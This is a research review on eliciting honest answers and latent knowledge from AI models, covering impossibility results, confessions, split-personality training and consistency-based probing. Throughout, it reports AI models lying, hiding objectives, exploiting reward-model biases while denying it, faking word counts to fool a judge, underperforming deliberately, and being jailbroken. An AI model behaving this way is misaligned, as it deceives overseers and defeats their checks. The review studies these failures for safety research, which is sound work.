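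The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, so the simulator might be the usual result of training or a very rare one. The theorem also requires the evaluator to be wrong about something, because the simulator would be truthful, and therefore harmless, if the evaluator were right about everything.

### How far behaviour can predict behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived exact limits on how well observers can predict what an agent will do in new situations by studying its decisions. They made assumptions that favour the observers: the agent has a causal model of the world, correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment, and always chooses what it expects to earn the most reward, and the observers know what that reward is.

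In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure affects recovery, and hidden factors such as fitness affect both. The AI will now treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. The researchers built two causal models that make the same predictions about everything observed so far but different predictions about these new patients. The models' equations give the following recovery rates.

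| Treatment | Original patients, both models | New patients, one model | New patients, other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with one model would choose B, and an AI with the other would choose A. An AI's past decisions and their results don't show which model it has.

The reason is that only 40% of the original patients had healthy blood pressure without the drug. Under treatment B all of them recovered, and under treatment A half of them did. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment with healthy blood pressure. At worst, B would help none of them, for a total recovery rate of 40%. At best, A would help them all, for a total of 80%. Observers can rule out A only if B's worst case beats A's best case:

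Pr(healthy pressure and recovery under B) > Pr(healthy pressure and recovery under A) + Pr(unhealthy pressure under A)

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the data can't settle the question. If most patients' blood pressure had already been healthy, the unknown part would have been smaller and the data might have settled it. Data from more environments can also narrow the range.

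Bellot and colleagues obtained stronger negative results under weaker assumptions. If the AI knows that something in the environment has changed, but nobody has specified how, observers cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have recorded. The same is true if they have no idea how the AI's real goal relates to the reward they measured. If they know the two are closely related, they can again set some limits on what the AI will do.

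### Recovering a world model when the goal is known

More encouragingly, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an observer who knows the agent's goal can recover a model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. The proof covers agents that can pursue any of a wide range of goals on request, including goals with several steps. The observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible ways to succeed. A competent agent picks the one more likely to work, so the observer can estimate the probabilities from many such choices.

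If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. For a probability of 0.5 and an agent that plans perfectly, the error is at most 0.1 with 51 steps and 0.05 with 201. In tests on a small artificial environment, the method worked well on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

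Richens and colleagues describe environment, goal and policy as a triangle in which any two determine the third, though sometimes only with data from several goals or environments. The belief-to-answer graph has the same structure, with the reporting rule in place of the goal. Their method works because the researchers set the goal. Someone questioning a model that may be an evaluation simulator has its answers and wants to infer its beliefs, but doesn't know its goal.

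Richens and colleagues also proved that the method fails completely for agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. A model graded on a single answer is arguably closer to this case. They add that their theorem is about information contained in the agent's policy and does not establish what the agent knows. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and may act at random.

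### When the model has different concepts

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the true model, and that each question refers to one of them. Without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be. If nothing in the agent's model corresponds to "the diamond", the agent has no belief about the diamond to report.

Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching an AI's concepts to human ones *ontology identification*. An AI might think in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects, or predict society from principles that don't involve what any individual wants. They worry most about messier cases, in which part of the AI's thinking does not resemble anything a person would recognise as a concept. Someone training such a system to answer questions would have a lot of freedom to decide which internal states count as "diamond",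 and could choose a translation just because it makes the evaluator's answers correct.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when a translation is certain to exist. It considers two agents, such as a person and an AI, who make the same predictions about two pieces of evidence but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything the two pieces have in common, so that anyone who knows the variable learns nothing more about one piece from the other. The person's concept is then guaranteed to be computable from the AI's variable, whatever that variable is, if and only if the concept can be worked out from either piece of evidence alone.

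The temperature of a gas is an example. Two distant portions of gas have the same temperature, so either one reveals it, and given the temperature, they have nothing else in common. Any variable that accounts for what the portions share must therefore contain the temperature. A concept that translates in every case must also be computable from either piece of evidence alone, because the AI might use one of the pieces as its variable.

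Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts largely converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise. This is good reason to expect translations for common concepts, but less reason to expect them for hidden facts, because most pieces of evidence do not reveal a well-concealed theft. The theorem also has an approximate version, but it limits only the average uncertainty, so the person's concept and the AI's could still differ in rare cases. Even where a good translation exists, training may not find it.

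A question can be ambiguous even when the concepts match. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance to no rain tomorrow and a 40% chance to 10 millimetres. Asked how much rain there will be, it could honestly give its best guess (none), the average it expects (4 millimetres), or both probabilities. Friedl and colleagues choose the best guess, partly because language models mostly make plain statements, and note that the other readings would require a different definition of honesty.

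### Two ways out

The impossibility theorem also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. That assumption already contains much of the conclusion. The theorem further shows that correct feedback on checkable questions never rules out the simulator, so any grounds for confidence have to come from something other than that feedback.

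The generalisation route depends on training favouring honest models over simulators that score equally well. Christiano and colleagues give another reason to expect this bias, besides the understanding that the predictor already has. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reach conclusions, which an honest reporter does not need, so penalising complexity might favour honesty. Their counterexample is a network so large, and so unlike human thinking, that translating it into human terms is more complicated than modelling a person. They had somewhat more hope for penalising computing time, since an honest reporter can reuse the network's computation, but they found possible failures there too. Only experiments can show which way the bias runs in real language models.

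The other possibility is to use information from inside the model, as interpretability does. Two networks can give identical answers but compute them differently. An honest network works out whether the code is faulty and reports that, while a simulator also works out whether the engineer would notice a fault and reports that instead. Researchers who could read a network's belief about the code would not need to know its reporting rule.

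But they would have to be sure which belief they were reading. On the 1,000 training snippets, "this code is correct" and "the engineer will accept this code" are true of the same snippets, so a probe trained on those labels could have learned to detect either one, just like the model. Snippets with flaws hidden from the engineer would help too, because the two beliefs differ on them.

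## Training models to answer honestly on questions nobody can check

Developers following the generalisation route might train a model to find bugs in short programs, rewarding it for correct answers or for admitting its mistakes. They would then ask it about a program too long for anyone to read.

The model may have learned in pretraining both how code works and which faults programmers tend to miss. Training could therefore lead it either to report honestly on the long program or to give the verdict the evaluator would reach.

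Nobody can grade answers to questions that are beyond checking, so researchers test honesty training on questions whose answers they know but have kept out of the training. The test needs to include questions that the evaluator would get wrong. Testing on a new subject is not enough, because the evaluator would usually still be right about it.

### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to collect training data on which a reporter that imitates a human would answer wrongly. In their first proposal, one person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who checks only three others will miss the theft, and so will a reporter that imitates that observer. But a reporter could instead imitate a more thorough person who checks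 all hundred flaws. It would get the training answers right and still miss a theft that relied on physics no human knows.

AI assistants might teach people that physics, which would let them label more cases. But training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If computing power is limited, people could understand less about folding than the predictor has learned, and the reporter could imitate the best-informed person the assistants could teach with the computing power available.

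A more speculative method, *imitative generalisation*, searches directly for the change in people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. This might give them everything the predictor knows. But the picture that predicts best might not contain anything people recognise as a diamond or a robber, and then they couldn't use it to label the videos.

### Penalising the simulator

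Since better data might not be enough, Christiano and colleagues also considered penalties on how a reporter works. Training would minimise the sum of two terms:

error on the training questions + penalty

If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training selects the one with the lower penalty. A penalty that was reliably lower for the translator would therefore get around Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

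A penalty on *complexity* fails if the predictor's concepts are so far from human ones that the translator needs enough layers to make it more complex than the simulator. To count the people in a room, for example, a translator might have to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, and then to solid bodies.

A penalty on *computation time* could fail if the training questions are easy, because simulating a person's reasoning might be quicker than looking up the answer in a huge predictor. Harder questions don't necessarily help, because both reporters could fail on some of them, such as a question that depends on an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues thought that a cleverly chosen set of questions might still favor the translator.

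They also proposed penalising reporters that rely on *results the predictor computes late*. The predictor computes the theft before the final video, so the translator can answer earlier than the simulator. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether he will take it, so the simulator can answer first.

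Training could also penalize reporters that *work with many different predictors*. A translator is specific to one predictor and would produce gibberish with another, whereas a simulator needs only the video. But a simulator could check which predictor it was attached to and output nonsense if it was the wrong one. This check is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, as a huge simulation of atoms that all follow the same laws would be.

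Finally, training could penalise inconsistent answers. Given two almost identical scenes, a simulator might report tampering only in the one where people can see it. A more sophisticated simulator could make its answers pass every consistency check people know how to apply. That might take more computation than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues argue that it need not, but describe their argument as far from conclusive. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

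### Early experiments

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied *weak-to-strong generalisation* in 2023. They trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stood in for a person supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The strong model corrected some of the weak one's mistakes, whereas an evaluation simulator would have copied them all.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* offers an explanation. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and for a model that already understands a task, doing it correctly may be a simpler pattern than doing it with someone else's mistakes. In support of this, Burns and colleagues found that first training the strong model on unlabelled material from the task reliably improved its results. The model still copied some errors. Predictable errors, such as a rater's preference for answers that agree with the rater, are probably the hardest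 to remove. They are also the errors a fully optimised model would learn, according to Friedl and colleagues' theorem.

Another 2023 experiment tested reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's early LLaMA models to judge which of two responses followed an instruction better, then tried them on 69 kinds of unfamiliar material. They measured *elicitation*, the share of examples a model judged correctly out of those it was able to judge correctly. They estimated that ability by training the model directly on the new material.

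The 30-billion-parameter model averaged 85% accuracy when the material became harder, or changed language or subject. For example, after training on easy visual puzzles, it solved 75% of much harder ones. It averaged 53%, about the same as guessing, on tests that separated following instructions from things that often go with it, such as agreeing with the user or repeating a common misconception. Larger models did no better on these tests. The researchers concluded that the models favoured personas resembling internet text. The models would have done better overall by choosing the response more likely to appear in the pretraining data. Results were similar when the models had to judge truthfulness.

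These models could therefore handle harder questions without having learned to judge what the researchers wanted. Later work mostly starts from post-trained assistants, and much of it trains them to report their own lies and misconduct rather than to answer general questions. Generalizing from easy questions to hard ones remains difficult. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found no method that reliably handled three realistic challenges.

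### Training on a model's own lies

In 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of making models honest and detecting their lies. They used five settings in which models say things they believe to be false. In three of these, the researchers had trained the models to lie and so knew what each was hiding. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the work, reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. When the researchers asked the models separately whether they had lied, the replies distinguished lies from honest statements with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88.

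The assumption behind this kind of training is that dishonesty is partly a general habit, so correcting it on some subjects reduces it on others. The models lied less about facts that the honesty training did not cover, which supports this assumption. But those facts differed from the training examples in subject rather than difficulty, and about a third of the answers were still not honest.

The training also seems to need cases in which the model would otherwise lie. If a model already says that elephants are larger than mice, rewarding it for saying so won't make it more honest. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on 770 examples in which they admitted factual errors. When questioned, the trained models revealed almost every hidden objective that researchers had given them in a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation), while models without this training revealed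 almost none.

The researchers had trained the models to give a deliberately false first answer in half of the training examples. In an unpublished follow-up, they trained only the admissions, and the benefit almost disappeared. The models had already been admitting such errors every time, so there was no dishonesty to correct. This is a problem for the generalisation route, because developers most need to prevent the lies they can't catch, and they can't train on those.

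Training on some kinds of lie may not help with others. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied in a transcript. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training. Training on one false denial of ability helped the models detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The models had apparently learned what particular kinds of lie look like.

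Hopkins and colleagues suggest several reasons. In one setting, a star next to a wrong option led the model to choose it, and it then gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. The part of the process that wrote the explanation may have had no information about the star's effect. A model may also change its answer as a reflex, or really hold a different belief while playing a role. The untrained Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked. But most models did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether "you" had, which suggests that much of their success came from reading the transcript rather than from access to their own beliefs.

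It is also hard to know which answers are lies. To label lies, Hopkins and colleagues compared answers given under pressure with answers to neutral questions, then gave GPT-5 the correct answers and had it review the results. The review changed about a quarter of the labels. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie often cannot be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. If a model has learned a false answer so well that it believes it, the model is not lying when it gives that answer and has no lie to confess.

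### Confessions

A model that cheats on a task has an incentive to hide it if admitting it would lose it the reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presented an early proof of concept that removes this incentive. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession that lists what a good answer should have achieved, whether its own answer did so, and any uncertainties. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and receive another for admitting that it cheated.

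The judge can make mistakes too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty can still be the best strategy. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward on average. A false confession might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but an honest one can show exactly how the model tricked the tests. If that convinces the judge more than half the time, the honest confession earns more on average.

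The researchers tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. As training continued, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet by the end the model was admitting nearly all of the failures. The researchers could check both the answers and the confessions by counting the words themselves.

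This experiment comes closest, among recent ones, to training on questions that the evaluator can't check. But the judge could recognise a miscounted sentence once the model had pointed it out, and the model learned to confess on the same kind of task. An evaluation simulator that could predict which faults the judge would never be able to confirm would confess only to the others. If it reported that nothing was wrong, checking that report would be as hard as checking the original work.

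Barak and colleagues also tested confessions in situations that differed from the training, looking for a particular kind of misconduct in each. Training made the model more likely to state plainly that its misconduct had made it fail an objective, and less likely to say that it was unsure. The model confessed less well to deliberate underperformance. It often admitted giving wrong answers, but not that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring too high. The researchers found no deliberate omissions in the unsuccessful confessions, either before or after training. Training may therefore have made the confessions more thorough rather than more honest.

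The method assumes that the model knows what it did wrong and that asking for a confession makes it follow a different reporting rule. The first assumption often fails, since most missing confessions came from confusion. The second is uncertain. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of training the model to be honest in a specially marked section of its answer, but none worked better than training the assistant to be more honest in general and then asking it to fill in such a section. Even after training, the marked section contained some of the same lies as the ordinary answers.

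Confession training doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, so developers can use it on every task a model trains on. But without known answers, nothing corrects the judge's predictable mistakes. In a small replication with an 8-billion-parameter model, confessions remained honest when the system prompt pressed the model not to be honest, unless the prompt contained an explicit jailbreak (text designed to override the model's training).

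### An honest reporter in a removable adapter

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) put the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that they can switch on or off. The model first answers with the adapter off. The researchers then switch it on and add an instruction to review the answer, and the reporter writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". Training the reporter can't affect the model's ordinary answers, because the adapter is off when the model produces them.

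Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks for the training examples, each with two versions of the system prompt, one neutral and one that encouraged misconduct, for example by telling the model not to upset the person whose essay it was assessing. In each example, the model answered under one of the two prompts. Claude then wrote the review that the reporter should give, using answers produced under both. A reviewer who saw only the answer wouldn't have this information, so the reporter should be less able to succeed by imitating an outside reviewer. Dietz and colleagues made 28,321 such examples on 11 topics, using models from three families.

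The researchers' main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, and to deny doing so. They knew which answers exploited a bias, and tested equal numbers of answers that did and didn't.

| Reviewer | Exploits detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
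| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The honest reporter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

A reporter whose training had left out reward hacking and related topics also averaged 96.0%. Some of the ordinary Llama's disadvantage may have come from its lack of training as a reviewer rather than its lack of the hidden knowledge. The written reviews are better evidence of that knowledge because they often named the invented biases and even the fictional Oxford study that described them, neither of which appeared in the reporter's training examples. The reporter could also often list several of the biases in an empty conversation, with no answer to review.

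The method assumes that the adapter changes what the model reports without changing what it believes. It is unclear how directly the reporter reads the original beliefs, because in the best-performing version the adapter was on while the model reprocessed the whole conversation, which altered the activations. When the reporter had to use the original activations, the average fell to 85–87%.

Dietz and colleagues also tried to estimate how much the reporter relied on the model's own reasoning. They swapped the system prompts so that the prompts no longer matched the answers. A Gemma model trained and tested on its own answers lost 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. One trained and tested on a Qwen model's answers lost 4.5 points. This second loss couldn't come from the Gemma model's own reasoning, because it hadn't written those answers. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's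 knowledge of its own reasoning. The estimate is rough because it assumes that superficial clues were equally useful in both sets of answers.

On topics left out of its training, a reporter for Qwen3 14B was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 81.0% for a probe on the same model. These topics were new but not necessarily harder. But the reporters were very bad at detecting invented statistics without specific training. A model may make up a number without representing it as false, in which case an honest reporter would have nothing to report.

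The reporter can also be misled. An automated attacker that targeted the review itself succeeded after only about four attempts on average. Adding a sentence about noticing a jailbreak protected a Qwen model through 50 attempts but made no difference to a Gemma model.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to use a model's tendency to fit its answers to whoever is judging them. During training, each example comes with a description of the evaluator, including its weaknesses. When developers later use the model, they tell it that its evaluator is ideal. In the causal model of an answer, this makes part of the reporting rule an explicit input that developers can set. The method assumes that the model can work out from its experience with flawed evaluators what an ideal one would reward, and that it knows the answer an ideal evaluator would want.

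In the first experiment, researchers trained a small Llama model on political writing with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They labelled each example with its slant and then asked the model for writing labelled "unbiased". An automated judge rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline. Most political questions have no single right answer, so the experiment tested even-handedness rather than honesty.

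The second experiment used questions with a clear right answer. A small Qwen model had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Each example included a suggestibility score, *s*, which determined the reward for agreeing with the user.

| User's sum | Reward for agreeing | Reward for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Right | the larger of 1 and *s* | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

At *s* = 1.2, agreeing with a wrong sum earned 1.2 points and correcting it earned 1. The researchers trained the model with scores from 0.5 to 1.5 and tested it with a label of zero. It accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Results varied widely between training runs. Six of the nine runs learned to follow the label, while the other three remained about as agreeable as before.

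The model had not seen a label of zero in training, but whenever *s* was below 1, the truthful answer had earned the most reward. Some evaluators had therefore already rewarded the model for correcting the user, and it could do the same in the test. The test sums were also no harder than the training ones. On a question that no evaluator in training could judge correctly, the model would have no such examples, and would have to infer from the description alone that an ideal evaluator rewards the truthful answer.

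## Searching for beliefs by logical consistency

People can't supply the right labels for questions whose answers nobody can check, but they know some rules that the right labels must follow. For example, if "Cats are mammals" is true, then "Cats are not mammals" is false. If a model represents what is true, those representations presumably follow such rules, at least roughly, so researchers have tried to find a model's beliefs by looking for internal representations that follow them.

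Researchers can use logical consistency in both routes. They can search the activations for a pattern that satisfies the rules, or search for a consistent set of answers and train the model on those. Both methods assume that only the model's beliefs will satisfy the rules, much as honesty training assumes that only an honest model will give good answers. The risk is also similar, because either search could find an evaluator's verdicts instead, which can be just as consistent as the truth.

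### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. CCS starts from a list of yes-or-no questions and has five steps.

1. Write each question out with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call these texts *x*⁺ and *x*⁻.
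2. Run both through the model and record the activations at the end of each text.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this normalisation, the probe might just detect which word came last.
4. Train a probe that turns each text's activations into a number *p* between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true.
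5. Answer each question by averaging *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). An average above 0.5 means yes.

The training in step 4 minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

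| Pair | *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and confident | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Consistent but undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gave 0.1 and 0.9 in the first row would have the same loss. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the better result, which requires knowing the answers. They also describe a way to identify the "true" end without labels, in principle, using statements joined with "and".

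They tested CCS on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In a more interesting test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS had apparently found information that the misleading prompt kept out of the model's answers.

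### Any property can satisfy the loss

CCS assumes that few things inside a model besides truth obey the rule about negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth at all. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now suppose a probe gives *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. Its loss is

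[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

The second term is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero, so the probe has a perfect loss. Its final answer to each question is *h*, which indicates only whether the number of letters is even.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Given any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. (The proof uses a slightly corrected loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.)

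Neither theorem shows that CCS will find the wrong property. A probe that takes a weighted sum of activations can detect only some properties, and training might still favour truth. But if training does favour truth, it must be because truth stands out in the activations, since the loss gives it no advantage.

### Banana or shed

To see what CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each pair of texts described the same review as "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. A probe could ignore the reviews and still get a perfect loss:

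| Last word | Label in the text | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | Positive | 1 |
| Banana | Negative | 0 |
| Shed | Positive | 0 |
| Shed | Negative | 1 |

In each pair, the outputs add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero. The averaged answer is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for every "Banana" review and (0 + 0)/2 = 0 for every "Shed" review.

CCS classified the original reviews well, but adding the extra words reduced its accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes identified the last word perfectly. The researchers trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values, and only some learned the word. The effect was weaker on a task about the topics of texts, where the correct answer stood out more, and in a model that had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

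Ending a question with "Banana" is artificial, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. They told the model that Alice was an expert whom everyone agreed with, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's stated opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though the instruction-tuned model showed a clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

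In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers about companies, but did not give her opinion on the text. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while answering well on other topics. The two other models did not show this pattern. The researchers caution that even the explicit version doesn't prove that a probe had found a representation of Alice's beliefs, because it might only have detected whether the word she used matched the label at the end.

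### Do networks encode the combination?

The banana result puzzled some readers, because a probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Banana" would have a high loss. It would give 1 to both texts in a pair, for a loss of 2. The probe in the table has to detect whether a text either ends in "Banana" or has the label "negative", but not both. This condition is called an exclusive or (XOR).

A weighted sum can't compute an XOR from two separate signals. Suppose the last word and the label each add a fixed amount to the probe's score. The two texts that should get a 1 contain "Banana", "Shed", "positive" and "negative" once each between them, and so do the two that should get a 0. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so no threshold can separate them. The probe can only work if the network has already computed the XOR and stored it as a signal of its own.

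Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that networks do this. Normalisation removes the signal for the label but leaves the signal for the combination. He suggested that a network might store the combination because, with signals for two properties and their XOR, later layers can obtain any logical combination of the two from a weighted sum.

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) set out to prove Shah wrong. Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, and randomly put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present had no obvious use for the model, LLaMA-2-13B, but a probe could detect it almost perfectly, as it could every other combination Marks tried. When Marks normalised the negated and ordinary statements separately, probes could no longer detect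 negation but could still detect the combination. Marks concluded that Shah had been right.

It is less clear how general this is. A reader who tried a different model detected each property with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%. That is weak evidence of an XOR signal, because a probe can get 75% just by detecting whether at least one of the properties is present. Several readers suggested that the XOR signals are side effects of a network computing many things in the same limited space.

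Marks also worried that such signals should make ordinary probes fail whenever the test data differ from the training data, but the probes often still work. The reply was that simple properties usually stand out more than XORs, so an ordinary probe mostly finds a simple property. CCS is more vulnerable to XORs because normalisation removes one of the most prominent simple signals. Removing the XORs as well would not help, because the signal CCS is meant to find is itself an XOR. A text that labels a review is false when exactly one of the label and the review's sentiment is negative, and true otherwise.

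### How much work the consistency rule does

Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. PCA doesn't use the rule about negation, but its answers agreed with CCS's far more often than their accuracy alone would explain. Both methods seem to find whatever is most prominent in the activations, with the rule adding little. Their accuracy also depended on the wording of the prompt. On questions about common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret everything literally made both methods more accurate, though the instruction shouldn't have changed what the model knew.

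*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing distractions such as Alice's opinion by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. Another option is to use stricter rules, since *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) notes that any yes-or-no variable should obey the negation rule. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter rules would be enough, because a model can represent the beliefs of people and characters, and those may obey the same rules as the model's own beliefs.

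### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels instead of a pattern in the activations. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. The idea is that if all the labels reflect a single concept the model understands, such as mathematical correctness, the model should be able to guess any one of them after seeing the rest. The score of a set of labelled examples *D* is

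*U*(*D*) = α × Σ log Pr(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of inconsistencies)

where *x*ᵢ is an example, *y*ᵢ is its label, and α sets how much predictability counts relative to consistency.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
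- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Consistency requires one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of these sets rate honesty as better in one pair and cheating as better in the other, so their labels are hard to predict from one another. Of the other two, the set that marks the second and fourth claims as true better fits the model's understanding of "harmless". Having that word in the question therefore helps identify which label means "true", which the CCS loss can't do.

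There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts by labelling about eight examples at random. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor start, but it does this less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels or put the labelled examples in its prompt.

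Consistency contributes little to the score. At the researchers' usual starting value of α = 50, raising the probability of one label from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 29 points, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2. The consistency rules mainly stop the search from giving every example the same label, which would make the labels very easy to predict. Without the rules, the search did this almost every time on one task but rarely on another.

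The results were much better than those of CCS. The table shows the percentage of test examples each method classified correctly with pretrained Llama models.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
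| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowdworkers' labels) |

ICM also did well at judging which of two blog posts a man had written. People got 60% right, while ICM got about 80%, the same as a model trained on correct labels. In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used labels from a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. An automated judge rated it about as highly on average as an assistant trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

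The blog test shows that ICM can go beyond what its human evaluators can do, and the test on misconceptions shows that it doesn't always repeat popular mistakes. But people have already identified and corrected those misconceptions in writing, so a pretrained model has had a chance to learn that they are false. If people are wrong about something and nobody has noticed, "what people believe" may be a more prominent concept than "what is true", and labels based on it would predict one another very well.

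ICM also fails when nothing leads the model to the intended concept. Wen and colleagues decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, then used ICM to label which poem was better. It did no better than guessing. ICM's labels reflect the model's interpretation of the question, which may differ from the asker's.

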